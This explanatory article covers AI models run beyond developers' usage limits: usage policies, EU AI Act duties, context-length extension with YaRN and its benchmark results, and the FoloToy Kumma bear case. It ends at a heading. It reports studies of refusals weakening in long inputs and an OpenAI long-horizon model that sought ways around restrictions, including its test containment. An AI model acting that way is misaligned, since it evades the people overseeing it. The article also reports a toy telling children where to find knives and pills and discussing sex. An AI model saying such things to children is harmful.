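# Operating AI models beyond a developer's recommended usage limits

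## What usage limits are and who sets them

A usage limit is a boundary within which a developer recommends using its artificial-intelligence (AI) model. Limits cover the length of the input text, the purposes the model may be used for, the machines and settings it runs on, and which version is used. Developers may set them to mark how far they have tested a model, keep it out of a trade that the law regulates, rule out a use they consider harmful, or ration computing capacity. Organisations that deploy models exceed these limits, sometimes knowingly and sometimes because nobody told them about the limits. Armies, airlines and hospitals were running equipment outside its makers' instructions before AI existed, occasionally for good reasons.

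### From the developer to the end user

A developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, trains a model and publishes it or sells access to it. A host runs models on its own computers and sells access to them. Some developers host their own models, and companies such as Databricks, which sells data-processing software, also host other companies' models. A deployer uses a model in a product, a service or an internal process. A user types a question, perhaps into an app whose maker has never dealt directly with the developer.

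OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the edition effective 20 November 2026, prohibits building or offering AI tools that give other people tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It also prohibits suggesting that the AI itself holds professional credentials. Suppose a small company wants to sell a legal-advice app and rents an OpenAI model from a host.

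A hosting company's copy of a developer's usage rules can become outdated. Databricks posted the 29 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) on its documentation site. Practice Source, a legal-industry site, quoted that edition's rule on advice, which gave legal and medical advice as examples. OpenAI has since removed the examples and reworded the rule to focus on people who build or offer tools for others. Saved copies do not include later changes, and OpenAI's changelog has fourteen entries between February 2021 and October 2026. At recent rates, an app maker's copy would be outdated in about a year.

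An app maker also has its own contract with the model developer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require customers to use the company's programming interfaces (APIs) according to the documentation and to make sure their end users do the same. The documentation is a set of web pages, so customers have to keep checking it. Under xAI's terms for its Grok models, selling access to an app maker creates no direct contract between xAI and the app's users, so those users learn about any limits from the app maker.

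Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to its models, including people who use other companies' products. The operator of a consumer chatbot must tell users that they are talking to an AI, but need not name Anthropic or its model, Claude. The policy can therefore bind people who have no way of finding out whose policy it is. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* do require an employer that buys Claude for Work to tell its staff that the Usage Policy applies to them.

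Staff at the organisation that deploys a model may also be unaware of its usage limits. *Model Overreach / Expanded Use*, part of a risk catalogue from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, describes a firm that introduces a language model to help with client communications and whose staff later use it to generate investment advice. In another of its examples, employees use a tool meant for summarising internal reports to draft loan agreements. FINOS attributes this to overconfidence and a habit of treating the software as a human expert. These examples are illustrations, not documented incidents, but the mechanism is plausible because the person who agreed to the terms may never have spoken to the person who finds a new use for the tool.

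### Four kinds of limit

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. A model's context length is the number of tokens it can take into account at once, input and output together. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) give a maximum supported length of 131,072 tokens for Evon v3.3, Gnani.AI's model for English and eight Indian languages. They trained the model directly on sequences of that length, but caution that this "establishes a trained sequence length, not uniform capability across it."

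A limit in tokens is also hard to convert into words. The Evon model uses 2.3 tokens per word for Tamil in its own script and almost 6 for Tamil in Latin letters, so its supported length holds roughly 57,000 words in Tamil script but only 22,000 in Latin letters. A deployer that tested the model on Tamil script could reach the limit at well under half the expected word count once customers typed in Latin letters.

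Limits on the field of use concern what a model is for. In its service terms, OpenAI describes its services as "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". This statement of intention is weaker than a ban, and the same terms cover ChatGPT for Healthcare. However, customers may not use that product to analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, and clinicians may not rely primarily or solely on its output when making decisions about a patient.

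Load and settings cover how many requests a system receives, what hardware it runs on and how the operator configures it. OpenAI's *Advertising Terms*, which govern only its interfaces for advertising campaigns, require users to comply with "technical requirements, including rate limits and authentication requirements". A rate limit caps the number of requests in a given time. Settings can matter more than load because they change the system's output. Quantization, for example, stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Raj and colleagues compared an 8-bit version of Evon with the original on 32 benchmarks and found a mean change near zero. That result is much less useful to a deployer who compresses the model further than to one who runs the same 8-bit recipe.

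The last kind of limit concerns the model's version. OpenAI offers preview and beta services "as-is" to "allow testing and evaluation". They come without a warranty, and OpenAI's promise to cover certain legal claims applies only to its finished products. A company that builds a paid product on a preview model has gone past that limit, even if the model works perfectly. As a model ages, the developer may recommend a newer version or withdraw the snapshot (a dated, fixed version) that a deployer depends on.

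### Enforced, recommended and tested

An enforced limit is one that software imposes, for instance by rejecting an input that is too long. A recommended limit appears in a document or contract, and the software does not stop a user from exceeding it. The tested range is the set of conditions under which the developer measured the model's behavior, and it can be narrower than the range either limit allows.

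For Evon, the three kinds of limit can differ. The documentation gives a limit of 131,072 tokens. Evon is an open-weight model, meaning that Gnani.AI has published its parameters, and the permissive licence lets anyone with the hardware run it. Whoever runs it sets the enforced limit. A host short of memory, for example, might configure its software to refuse anything above 32,000 tokens. The model's design has no natural stopping point. Many language models attach a position to each token and need special adjustments to handle positions beyond those used in training, but Evon uses no explicit positions, so it has no position scheme that would run out at token 131,073.

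On HELMET, a set of long-text benchmarks, the score for exact retrieval (finding a particular item in the input) fell from 95.9 at about 8,000 tokens to 14.0 at the full length. Over the same range, the score for learning a task from examples in the input rose from 59.2 to 81.7. Effective context length, the length up to which a model still performs acceptably, therefore depends on both the model and the task, so a single figure for Evon would mislead some deployers.

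These scores come from a checkpoint, a saved state of the model, that predates its final training stages. With the same style of prompt, average recall rose from 57.1 to 84.0 in the released version. The average doesn't show how much of that improvement happened at the longest inputs, which matters to a deployer with long documents. Raj and colleagues say that tokens per word need to be measured separately for Punjabi and Odia, which the tokenizer work did not target. A 100,000-token contract in Punjabi would be within the recommended limit, but the hypothetical host would reject it for exceeding its cap. A host without the cap would accept it, and no rule would be broken, but there would be little evidence about how good the result would be.

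### What a deployer agrees to

A deployer that rents a model also accepts the developer's usage policy when it signs the contract. OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their policies effective November 2026. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, gives November 12 as the effective date of Anthropic's revision.

OpenAI has a single policy for all its products. Many of its rules are flat bans, such as those on weapons development and on facial-recognition databases without consent. Others are conditional, such as the rule that customers may not automate high-stakes actions in areas like credit, housing, employment or medicine without human review. OpenAI can grant exceptions case by case, and each applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions. The policy also includes rules on minors and requires resellers to get approval. Customers who break the policy can lose access.

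Until November 2022, developers had to register their applications with OpenAI, and for a time the company reviewed them before launch. It then dropped registration and turned to automated and manual monitoring for violations. This made it far easier to build on the models, but OpenAI no longer routinely learns what an application is for before people start using it.

Anthropic sorts its rules into three tiers: prohibitions for everyone, requirements for high-risk uses, and guidelines for particular products such as consumer chatbots. The high-risk tier lists eleven areas, including law, medicine, credit, insurance and hiring. Before a model's recommendation in one of these areas becomes advice or a decision, a qualified person with the authority to change it must review it, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. These requirements do not cover general information or internal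 drafting. Some favorable decisions also do not need human review. Where the law allows, an insurer may act on the model's recommendation to pay a claim without a human reviewer, but only if it pays the claim in full.

For equipment that can hurt people, Anthropic says that limits on speed, force, temperature or dose "must be enforced by the equipment or a controller independent of model output". This contractual limit therefore obliges the deployer to build an enforced one. In other cases, contractual and enforced limits don't always match. Anthropic runs safeguards that block some outputs in real time, but it notes that triggering a block does not by itself mean that the user has violated the policy. A user can also violate the policy without being blocked, since no filter can detect whether a qualified person really read the recommendation.

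A deployer can fall out of compliance without changing anything when the developer revises its policy. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage Policy Update* limited the company's high-risk requirements to outputs that reach consumers and exempted dealings between businesses. The current policy covers anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation. A company that sells other businesses software for ranking job applicants may have been exempt under the old wording and may need a qualified reviewer under the new one.

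### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will add legal duties to the contractual ones, but only for high-risk systems. Broadly, these are systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and systems that form part of products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as machinery. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties. Article 13 and the other high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Until then, and for all other systems, a deployer that departs from the developer's guidance is bound mainly by its contract and any other law that covers its trade.

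Under the Act's definitions, as reproduced by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a "provider" develops an AI system or has one developed and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority for more than private purposes. A company that builds an app on a rented model and sells it under its own brand is therefore a provider under the Act, although it is a deployer from the model developer's point of view.

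*Article 3* defines "instructions for use" as the information a provider gives a deployer about, in particular, the system's intended purpose and proper use. Digital Policy Alert reprints the definition of "intended purpose", which includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Advertising claims therefore count alongside any cautions in the manual.

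*Article 13*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions stating the system's intended purpose, the hardware it needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance, including software updates. Where appropriate, the instructions must also specify the input data. These items correspond fairly closely to field of use, load, version and input length. The provider must also state the accuracy level against which it tested and validated the system, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. Deployers of high-risk systems must therefore receive the tested range in writing, but no general rule now guarantees this to users of ordinary language models.

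*Article 26*, in the European Commission's copy of May 2026, which predates the Omnibus, sets out deployers' duties. Deployers must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions, and must put competent people in charge of oversight. They must monitor the system's operation and keep any of its logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when they follow the instructions, they must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities.

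A deployer that changes a system's intended purpose can take on much heavier duties. Under *Article 25*, again in the European Commission's edition, anyone who modifies the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. An employer that uses a general office assistant to rank job applicants might therefore have to write the instructions it would otherwise have received. The original provider must help, and since the Omnibus this explicitly includes disclosing known limitations and failure modes. But it doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A developer that forbids such uses therefore has no duty to explain those limitations to a deployer that ignores the ban, even though that deployer probably needs the explanation most.

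The employer may not have changed the purpose at all. CEELM's *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, an article in the legal press, describes two readings. Under the first, a developer that merely fails to prevent a use has not intended it, and most of the responsibility shifts to the deployer. Under the second, a developer that includes a high-risk application in its usage policy has acknowledged it as a function of the system. Anthropic's policy allows screening job candidates if a qualified person reviews the result, so under the second reading hiring would already be one of Claude's intended purposes, and the employer would remain a deployer.

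## Running language models on longer texts than they were built or tested for

Input length is an easy limit to exceed by accident. A customer may paste a whole contract into a chat window. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and uses other software to do so, adds the result of each step to the text it must process at the next one. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Jet-Long* that agents working on software accumulate more than 100,000 tokens per task. Developers train many models on sequences of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and deployers then adapt them to handle longer texts.

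Qwen3 is a family of open-weight models that the Qwen team at Alibaba Cloud released in April 2025. For Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, the team states two context lengths: 32,768 tokens "natively", and 131,072 with YaRN, a method for extending a trained model to longer texts. The gap comes from pre-training. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team trained the model on about 35 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096, then on hundreds of billions in sequences of 32,768. A table in the report nevertheless lists the context length as 128K (131,072), four times the longest sequence in pre-training.

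Qwen says it validated the model's performance up to 131,072 tokens with YaRN. A deployer that sends 100,000 tokens without switching YaRN on is therefore far outside the tested range.

### How a model keeps track of word order

A language model's attention mechanism computes two lists of numbers for each token, called a query and a key. It compares the current token's query with each earlier token's key, and the better they match, the more that earlier token influences the result. This comparison alone doesn't account for word order, so the model needs another way to tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

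Qwen3 uses rotary position encoding. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes the idea as rotating each query and key by an angle that is a multiple of the token's position. In practice the method splits the list of numbers into pairs and treats each pair as a hand on a dial. The hand for pair d turns by a fixed angle per token:

θ_d = b^(−2d/D)

Here D is the number of entries in the list, and b is a constant called the base. At position m, the hand has turned by m × θ_d. When the model compares tokens at positions m and n, only the difference, (m − n) × θ_d, affects the match, so the encoding represents the distance between the two tokens.

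The hands turn at different speeds. The fastest completes a turn about every six tokens, so it goes round more than 5,000 times in a text of 32,768 tokens, and training covers every angle it can take. A slow hand that needs 100,000 tokens for a full turn reaches only 118 degrees in the same text. If a deployer sends in a longer text and the model has to relate two words 60,000 tokens apart, the slow hand stands at 216 degrees, an angle that never occurred in training.

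Many language models encode a token's position as a set of angles that increase at different rates through the text. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) suggests that when an angle increases too slowly to complete a full turn within the training length, it is different at every position, so a model can learn to read absolute position from it. Past that length, the angle takes values the model hasn't learned to interpret, and the attention scores become erratic. Separately, a longer text divides attention among more tokens, so each relevant one gets a smaller share.

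### How YaRN rescales positions

The simplest way to run a model on longer texts is to divide every position by a scale factor, the desired length divided by the trained length. With a factor of 2, position 60,000 becomes 30,000, which returns the slowly rotating parts of the position encoding to angles the model saw in training. But this also slows the fast-rotating parts, which help the model keep neighbouring words in order. Peng and colleagues report that earlier projects could extend models this way by a factor of only about 8 before the output began to degrade, even after further training.

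YaRN treats the hands differently according to r, the number of turns each one makes within the trained length. For Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, Peng and colleagues recommend leaving a hand alone if it makes more than 32 turns and dividing its speed by s if it makes less than one. Hands in between get a mixture:

new speed = (1 − γ) × θ_d/s + γ × θ_d

The weight γ rises from 0 to 1 as r goes from 1 to 32. The slow hand in the example makes a third of a turn, so γ is 0 and YaRN divides its speed by the full factor. With a factor of 2, the hand is at 108 degrees at a distance of 60,000 tokens.

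YaRN also sharpens attention to offset its spread over more tokens. It multiplies both queries and keys by 0.1 × ln(s) + 1, where s is the factor by which the context is extended. Peng and colleagues fitted this formula to Llama models. It raises the matching scores by about 14 percent when s is 2 and about 30 percent when s is 4.

When Peng and colleagues first used YaRN, they usually trained the model further. They extended Llama 2 by training it for another 400 steps on texts of about 64,000 tokens. Qwen applies YaRN to Qwen3 only when the model is running. Other developers build it in from the start. According to *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), the open model Olmo 3 went through pre-training with a YaRN factor of 8 and has a native context length of up to 64K. A deployer therefore can't tell just from a model's use of YaRN whether it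 is running beyond the lengths it was trained on.

### Choosing the factor

Qwen gives the example of an application whose texts are typically 65,536 tokens long. That is twice the native length, so the right factor is 2. A factor of 4 would also bring every position into the familiar range, but it would squeeze the positions together more than necessary. For the slow hand above, two passages 10,000 tokens apart differ by 36 degrees in the original model, 18 degrees at a factor of 2 and 9 degrees at a factor of 4. Qwen's sample configuration sets the factor to 4, so a deployer that copies it unchanged will get the larger squeeze even when a smaller factor would be enough.

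When Qwen wrote these instructions, all the notable open-source programs for running models used the same factor for every input length. A 500-token email would go through the same rescaling and sharpening as a 100,000-token contract, although the model could have handled the email without either. Qwen warns that this may harm performance on shorter texts and recommends leaving YaRN off if the average length is no more than 32,768 tokens.

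Average text length is a poor guide for a deployer whose customers send texts of very different lengths. If most customers send emails and a few send contracts, the average will be low, but the contracts will still be too long for the model without YaRN. The deployer could run two copies of the model, one with YaRN and one without, and send only the long texts to the copy with YaRN.

The software can instead use a dynamic factor, which it recalculates as the text grows. In that case s stays at 1 up to the native length and rises only after that. Alibaba's hosting service, Model Studio, does this by default. A dynamic factor takes more care to program, because software normally stores the keys of earlier tokens for reuse, and changing the factor changes the rotation of all of them. A company that tries out Qwen3 on Alibaba's service and then moves it to its own servers with a fixed factor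 could get worse results on short texts with the same model and prompts.

The model's default settings can also be misleading. Qwen3-8B's default maximum is 40,960 tokens, with 32,768 reserved for the output and 8,192 for the prompt. This is already a quarter more than the native length. On its GitHub page, Qwen gives commands for starting a server that set Qwen3-8B's maximum to 131,072 tokens but don't include a YaRN option. If the server accepts that figure and nobody has added YaRN to the configuration file, the enforced limit will be four times the native length, with no rescaling.

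Software can also cut off text that the model could have handled. Qwen warns that Ollama, a popular program for running models on a personal computer, had a default context of 2,048 tokens and dropped the earliest tokens to make room for more. A user could paste in a long document well within Qwen3's native length and get an answer based only on the last few pages.

### What happens past the native length

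Tang and colleagues at NVIDIA tested Qwen3-8B with and without extension on RULER, a set of 13 artificial tasks such as finding items in a long text, tracking variables and answering questions. The table gives the average scores out of 100. "Dynamic NTK" is an older method that rescales by changing the base and adjusts the factor to the length of the text.

| Length | No extension | YaRN, fixed factor | Dynamic NTK |
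|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 84.6 | 84.8 | 84.6 |
| 8K | 78.8 | 81.0 | 78.9 |
| 16K | 81.2 | 74.2 | 81.2 |
| 32K (native) | 77.6 | 76.2 | 77.8 |
| 64K | 61.2 | 64.9 | 77.6 |
| 96K | 19.7 | 61.5 | 70.6 |
| 128K | 3.0 | 56.9 | 63.6 |

Without YaRN, Qwen3-8B is useless at 128K (131,072) tokens. YaRN restores a good part of its performance, but the model still works much less well than usual, scoring 57 compared with 78 at its native length.

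The harm to performance on short texts varies with the model and the length of the text. YaRN lowered Qwen3-8B's score by seven points at 16K but raised it by two at 8K. The smallest model in the study, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 70.3 to 17.2 at 16K, partly because YaRN often led it to produce no answer. Tang and colleagues were promoting their own method, Jet-Long, which scored 68.9 at 128K, so they had little incentive to find the best settings for YaRN. Their favorable results for dynamic NTK are more credible because it also competes with Jet-Long. Those results suggest that a deployer can get most of the benefit on long texts without reducing performance on short ones.

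There is no standard safety margin for exceeding a model's native length. Qwen3-8B lost about 16 points at twice its native length. Llama 3 8B scored 91.5 at its native length of 8K and practically zero at 16K. A deployer that doubled one model's length with acceptable results could make another model fail by doing the same.

Tang and colleagues also measured how well the base version of Qwen3-8B (the model before its training as an assistant) predicted the text of books. Without any extension, it predicted them as well at 64K as at 32K, although the assistant version's RULER score had dropped considerably by then. A model given too long a text may therefore miss facts in it while still producing output that reads normally, so the problem might go unnoticed.

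Qwen has since lengthened the native window, listing 256K tokens for its updated July 2025 models, extendable to 1 million. When Tang and colleagues tested one of these, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, it scored 74.7 at its full native length without YaRN and 62.2 with it. At 512K, twice the native length, it still scored higher without YaRN, 67.2 against 59.8. YaRN improved the score only at 1 million tokens, from 26.8 to 57.7. For texts of about 400,000 tokens, a deployer of this model might well do better to exceed the native length and leave YaRN off, at least for tasks like those in RULER.

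### Inside the advertised window

Poor results on long texts must have causes besides unfamiliar token positions. Gnani.AI's Evon model has no explicit position encoding, yet its scores for exact retrieval collapsed within its supported length. Other models also get worse long before their length limits.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tests 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Chroma has an interest in showing that models handle long inputs badly, because it works on retrieval, which picks out relevant passages so that a model has less to process. But the study kept each task the same and varied the amount of text around it, so harder questions cannot explain the decline in performance on longer inputs.

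In the basic test, the researchers hid a sentence in a collection of essays or scientific papers and asked a question that the sentence answered. They tested eight input lengths and eleven positions for the sentence. Performance fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less alike in meaning. This matters in practice because people searching a long document rarely know its exact wording. The sentence's position had no notable effect on performance.

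Performance fell when the researchers added one sentence that resembled the answer but was wrong, and it fell further when they added four. The effect grew as the text got longer. For example, one question asked for the best writing tip from a college classmate, and the added sentences gave tips from a college professor or a high school classmate. Claude models tended to say that they could not find the answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Contracts contain many near-identical clauses, so a deployer that processes them should probably prefer a model that fails by saying it cannot find the answer.

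All 18 models did better when Chroma's researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. The researchers have no explanation for this. Tests with shuffled text may therefore overstate how well a model will handle real documents.

The comparison closest to ordinary use involved 306 questions about past chats. Models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did significantly better with the short version. Reasoning before answering improved results with both versions but did not close the gap. This strongly supports trimming inputs, but it somewhat overstates how well retrieval software would do, because the researchers took the relevant parts from existing labels and corrected them by hand, whereas real software would sometimes pick the wrong parts.

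Chroma also asked models to copy out a series of up to 10,000 repeated words with one odd word among them. All of them got worse as the series grew. At 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B stopped copying and repeatedly wrote that it needed to take a break and perhaps go to the beach. The input and output together were well within its native length, but the researchers ran the test at a temperature of 0, which makes the model always choose the likeliest next token. Qwen suggests 0.7 for the mode they used. The researchers also used YaRN to extend the Qwen models' context length, so length may not be the only cause of this failure.

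Agents build up long inputs by collecting the text themselves. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tests this by giving an agent only a task description and leaving it to learn the rest by using tools. The benchmark keeps the task fixed and enlarges the environment, so an agent looking for an overdue invoice, for example, might face ten records in one run and thousands in the next. Such a test is more informative for a deployer than asking a model to find a sentence hidden in a pile of essays, since an agent can also fail by looking in the wrong place or by filling its context with text it doesn't need.

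### Refusals in long inputs

How often a model refuses harmful requests can also change with the length of its input. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) used tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents harmful or harmless assignments to carry out with simulated tools. They added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding, which consisted of random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles or other tasks that the agent was supposed to ignore. To make sure any decline came from the length, they used the easiest versions of the tasks, which included step-by-step instructions.

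GPT-4.1-nano, which accepts 1 million tokens, refused about 5 percent of harmful tasks without padding and about 40 percent with 200,000 random tokens of padding. Its score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 percent over the same range. Grok 4 Fast, which accepts 2 million tokens, refused less as the padding grew. The size of this drop is unclear because Hadeliya and colleagues report a fall from about 80 to about 10 percent in their summary but a fall by half in their results.

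Grok 4 Fast's refusals began to decline after 5,000 tokens, while its ability to complete tasks held up until somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000. In between, a deployer could have a model that is still competent but already less cautious. This range is more worrying than 200,000 tokens, where the model could not complete even harmless tasks and so would have been of little use to a criminal.

Some models were steadier. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about ten percentage points on harmless tasks, although its refusals jumped as it neared its maximum length. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested. The researchers tested GPT-5 only up to 150,000 tokens because it couldn't handle 200,000 tokens of padding, despite its stated limit of 400,000.

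Padding after the task did more damage than padding before it, possibly because the model then had to act on an instruction a long way back. This suggests a simple precaution: deployers could put the instruction, or repeat it, at the end of a long document. Hadeliya and colleagues also found that agents sometimes refused to continue only after they had used their tools. By then, an agent may have run a search or sent a message that can't be taken back.

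The study covers only four models, and the researchers reached them through commercial services that may add their own filters. Random tokens are also unlike anything a real agent would collect. The results show that refusal behaviour at short lengths is a bad predictor of refusal behaviour at long ones, but the exact percentages probably wouldn't carry over to a working product.

### Long conversations

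An hours-long conversation differs from padding because the user's earlier messages change what the later ones mean. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) admits that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. Filters in chatbot toys have also weakened as conversations went on.

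OpenAI did not say how many messages or tokens it takes, so deployers had no figure to enforce. A conversation could leave the safe range while still far short of the context length. The company did say that ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, but users can ignore the suggestion.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that it had trained ChatGPT to use earlier signs of distress or harmful intent when interpreting later requests. A separate model also writes "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry serious concerns over from one conversation to the next. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says it uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern.

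In OpenAI's internal tests on long single conversations, safe responses rose by 50 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 percent in cases involving harm to others. For risks spread over several conversations, the gains with GPT-5.5 Instant were 39 and 52 percent, respectively. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a gain of 50 percent could mean a rise from 20 to 30 safe responses in a hundred or from 60 to 90. The tests also focused on deliberately difficult cases, so they are a poor measure of how often ChatGPT fails in everyday use.

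OpenAI describes all of this as work on ChatGPT. A company that builds its own companion or counselling app on an OpenAI model may benefit from the training, but it can't assume that its product has anything like the safety summaries. It would have to build its own equivalent or end conversations before they get too long.

### Models that run for hours or days

Agents that work without supervision raise the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. When staff used it in a limited, monitored trial, it kept trying where earlier models would have given up, and it sometimes looked for ways around restrictions, including those meant to keep it inside its test environment. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed this behaviour, and the company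 paused access.

One of the causes OpenAI found was that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs. An instruction such as "post the results only internally" is of little use if the model no longer follows it when there are results to post. OpenAI trained the model specifically to retain instructions and says the model then followed its users' wishes for longer.

OpenAI also changed what it monitored. Many safety controls check one action at a time, but in a long run each action can look harmless while the sequence produces a result the user would never have approved. The new monitor follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

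In this case OpenAI was deploying its own model, with full access to the model, the logs and the people who had trained it, and it still found the limit only after exceeding it. An outside company that tests an agent for an hour and then lets it run for days is doing something similar with much less information. It can still take the same precautions by starting with few users and low stakes, watching complete runs, and keeping the ability to stop them.

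### Whether newer models hold up better

There is some evidence that newer models handle long texts better. The July 2025 Qwen model scored almost as well on RULER at 256K tokens as Qwen3-8B did at 32K, although the two also differ in size and design. GPT-5's refusals stayed level in a test where those of GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller and older model, rose sharply. OpenAI's results from 2026 suggest that training for long conversations and long runs improves behaviour in both. These results are the most relevant to current products, but they come from OpenAI's own tests.

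Newer models have not always done better than older ones. In Chroma's copying test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 outperformed newer Claude models up to its maximum output of 8,192 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 also scored lower than older Claude models on the full chat histories, because they more often declined to answer when they were unsure. Whether that makes them worse depends on how serious a wrong answer would be for the deployer.

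By May 2026 ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5.5 Instant, which neither Chroma nor Hadeliya and colleagues had tested. Deployers who want to know a current model's effective context length will have to measure it on their own documents and tasks. They should measure refusals separately, because GPT-4.1-nano refused more as inputs grew and performance fell, while Grok 4 Fast refused less.

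## Children's toys built on chatbots meant for adults

A rule about who may use a model can be harder to apply than a token limit, because a developer may have one rule for its own chatbot and another for companies that build products on the same model. OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but toy makers have put OpenAI's models into stuffed animals for much younger children. OpenAI's rules for developers don't forbid this.

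An AI toy uses a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection to send a child's words to a language model and speak the reply. Mattel's Hello Barbie, a doll from 2015, also talked over the internet, but it picked its replies from thousands of lines that writers had prepared, so someone could read them all before the doll went on sale. The maker of an AI toy can only test a sample of what the toy might say.

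### The Kumma tests

Kumma, a teddy bear made by the Singapore-based company FoloToy, cost $99 in 2025. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, although owners could choose another model on a website, and it had no setting for the child's age. The US PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer group that has reported on toy safety every year for four decades, bought Kumma and three other AI toys for testing. PIRG published the results on 13 November in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025).

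One of the four, Robot MINI, could not stay online long enough for a full test. The other two were Miko 3, a small robot on wheels, and Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's model of the same name. The researchers asked all three working toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence. They began with short exchanges, then held conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

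In short exchanges, the toys mostly avoided answering questions about sex, drugs and violence, but Kumma said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising the user to ask an adult. In longer conversations, it discussed sex in explicit detail. When the researchers raised one topic, Kumma introduced others, including role play between a teacher and a student. It also asked the user which of several sexual practices would be the most fun to try.

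Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way, and that the toys answered the same question differently at different times. The tests show what Kumma could say, but not how often a child would hear it. Still, the researchers did not have to use tricks to get the bear onto each new subject. A child who had learned a single word from an older sibling might have set off a similar conversation.

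Kumma's step-by-step instructions for lighting a match came from a different model, Mistral Large. Some press accounts confuse the two models' answers. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* also attributes the tips on finding knives and pills to Mistral, but PIRG got those from GPT-4o. The model matters because OpenAI's rules cover only what FoloToy did with OpenAI's models. A parent who changed the model on FoloToy's website would have put the bear under another developer's rules, probably without realising it.

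The other toys did better. Curio's Grok refused most questions about dangerous objects and kept to its boundaries in long conversations. Miko 3, set for a five-year-old, told the researchers where to find matches and plastic bags, but it normally kept no memory from one prompt to the next. That probably made it a duller companion, but it avoided the long exchanges in which a model's safeguards can weaken, as OpenAI had admitted three months earlier. A toy maker can limit a toy's memory in this way without access to the model's training.

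### Suspension and return

OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG's report came out, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. An OpenAI spokesperson said FoloToy had violated policies against using OpenAI's services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old". On 19 November FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN that the company had withdrawn Kumma and its other AI products from its website and was carrying out a safety audit.

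The audit took about a week. Landymore reports that FoloToy announced on a Monday, evidently 24 November, that it was restarting sales. Bacon (2025), in *AI-powered children’s toys are here, but are they safe?*, dates the announcement to the Friday of that week. FoloToy said it had strengthened its content moderation and added safety rules through its cloud system.

Accounts of what happened to FoloToy's access to OpenAI's models conflict more seriously. In late November, Landymore found GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking, then OpenAI's newest models, on the menu where customers choose Kumma's model. His headline said that OpenAI had restored access, but the article said only that OpenAI was "seemingly" allowing it, and neither company answered his questions. In December PIRG reported that Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes. In March 2026 FoloToy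 was still advertising GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked, according to Futurism.

OpenAI probably never formally lifted the suspension, since its March statement is later than the headline and OpenAI controls access. The menu shows only what FoloToy claimed to offer, and the claim may have been false. Futurism also suggests that FoloToy could have opened a new account under another name or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. If it used an open-weight model, the menu would still be wrong, since GPT-5.1 is not open-weight. FoloToy could also have avoided a ban on its own account by renting the model from a host.

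OpenAI did not give PIRG enough detail to settle the matter. If FoloToy did open a second account, it got around the suspension by doing little more than filling in a form again. If it didn't, the bear wasn't running the models that parents were choosing between. Customers had no way to check which was true.

### The limit that FoloToy crossed

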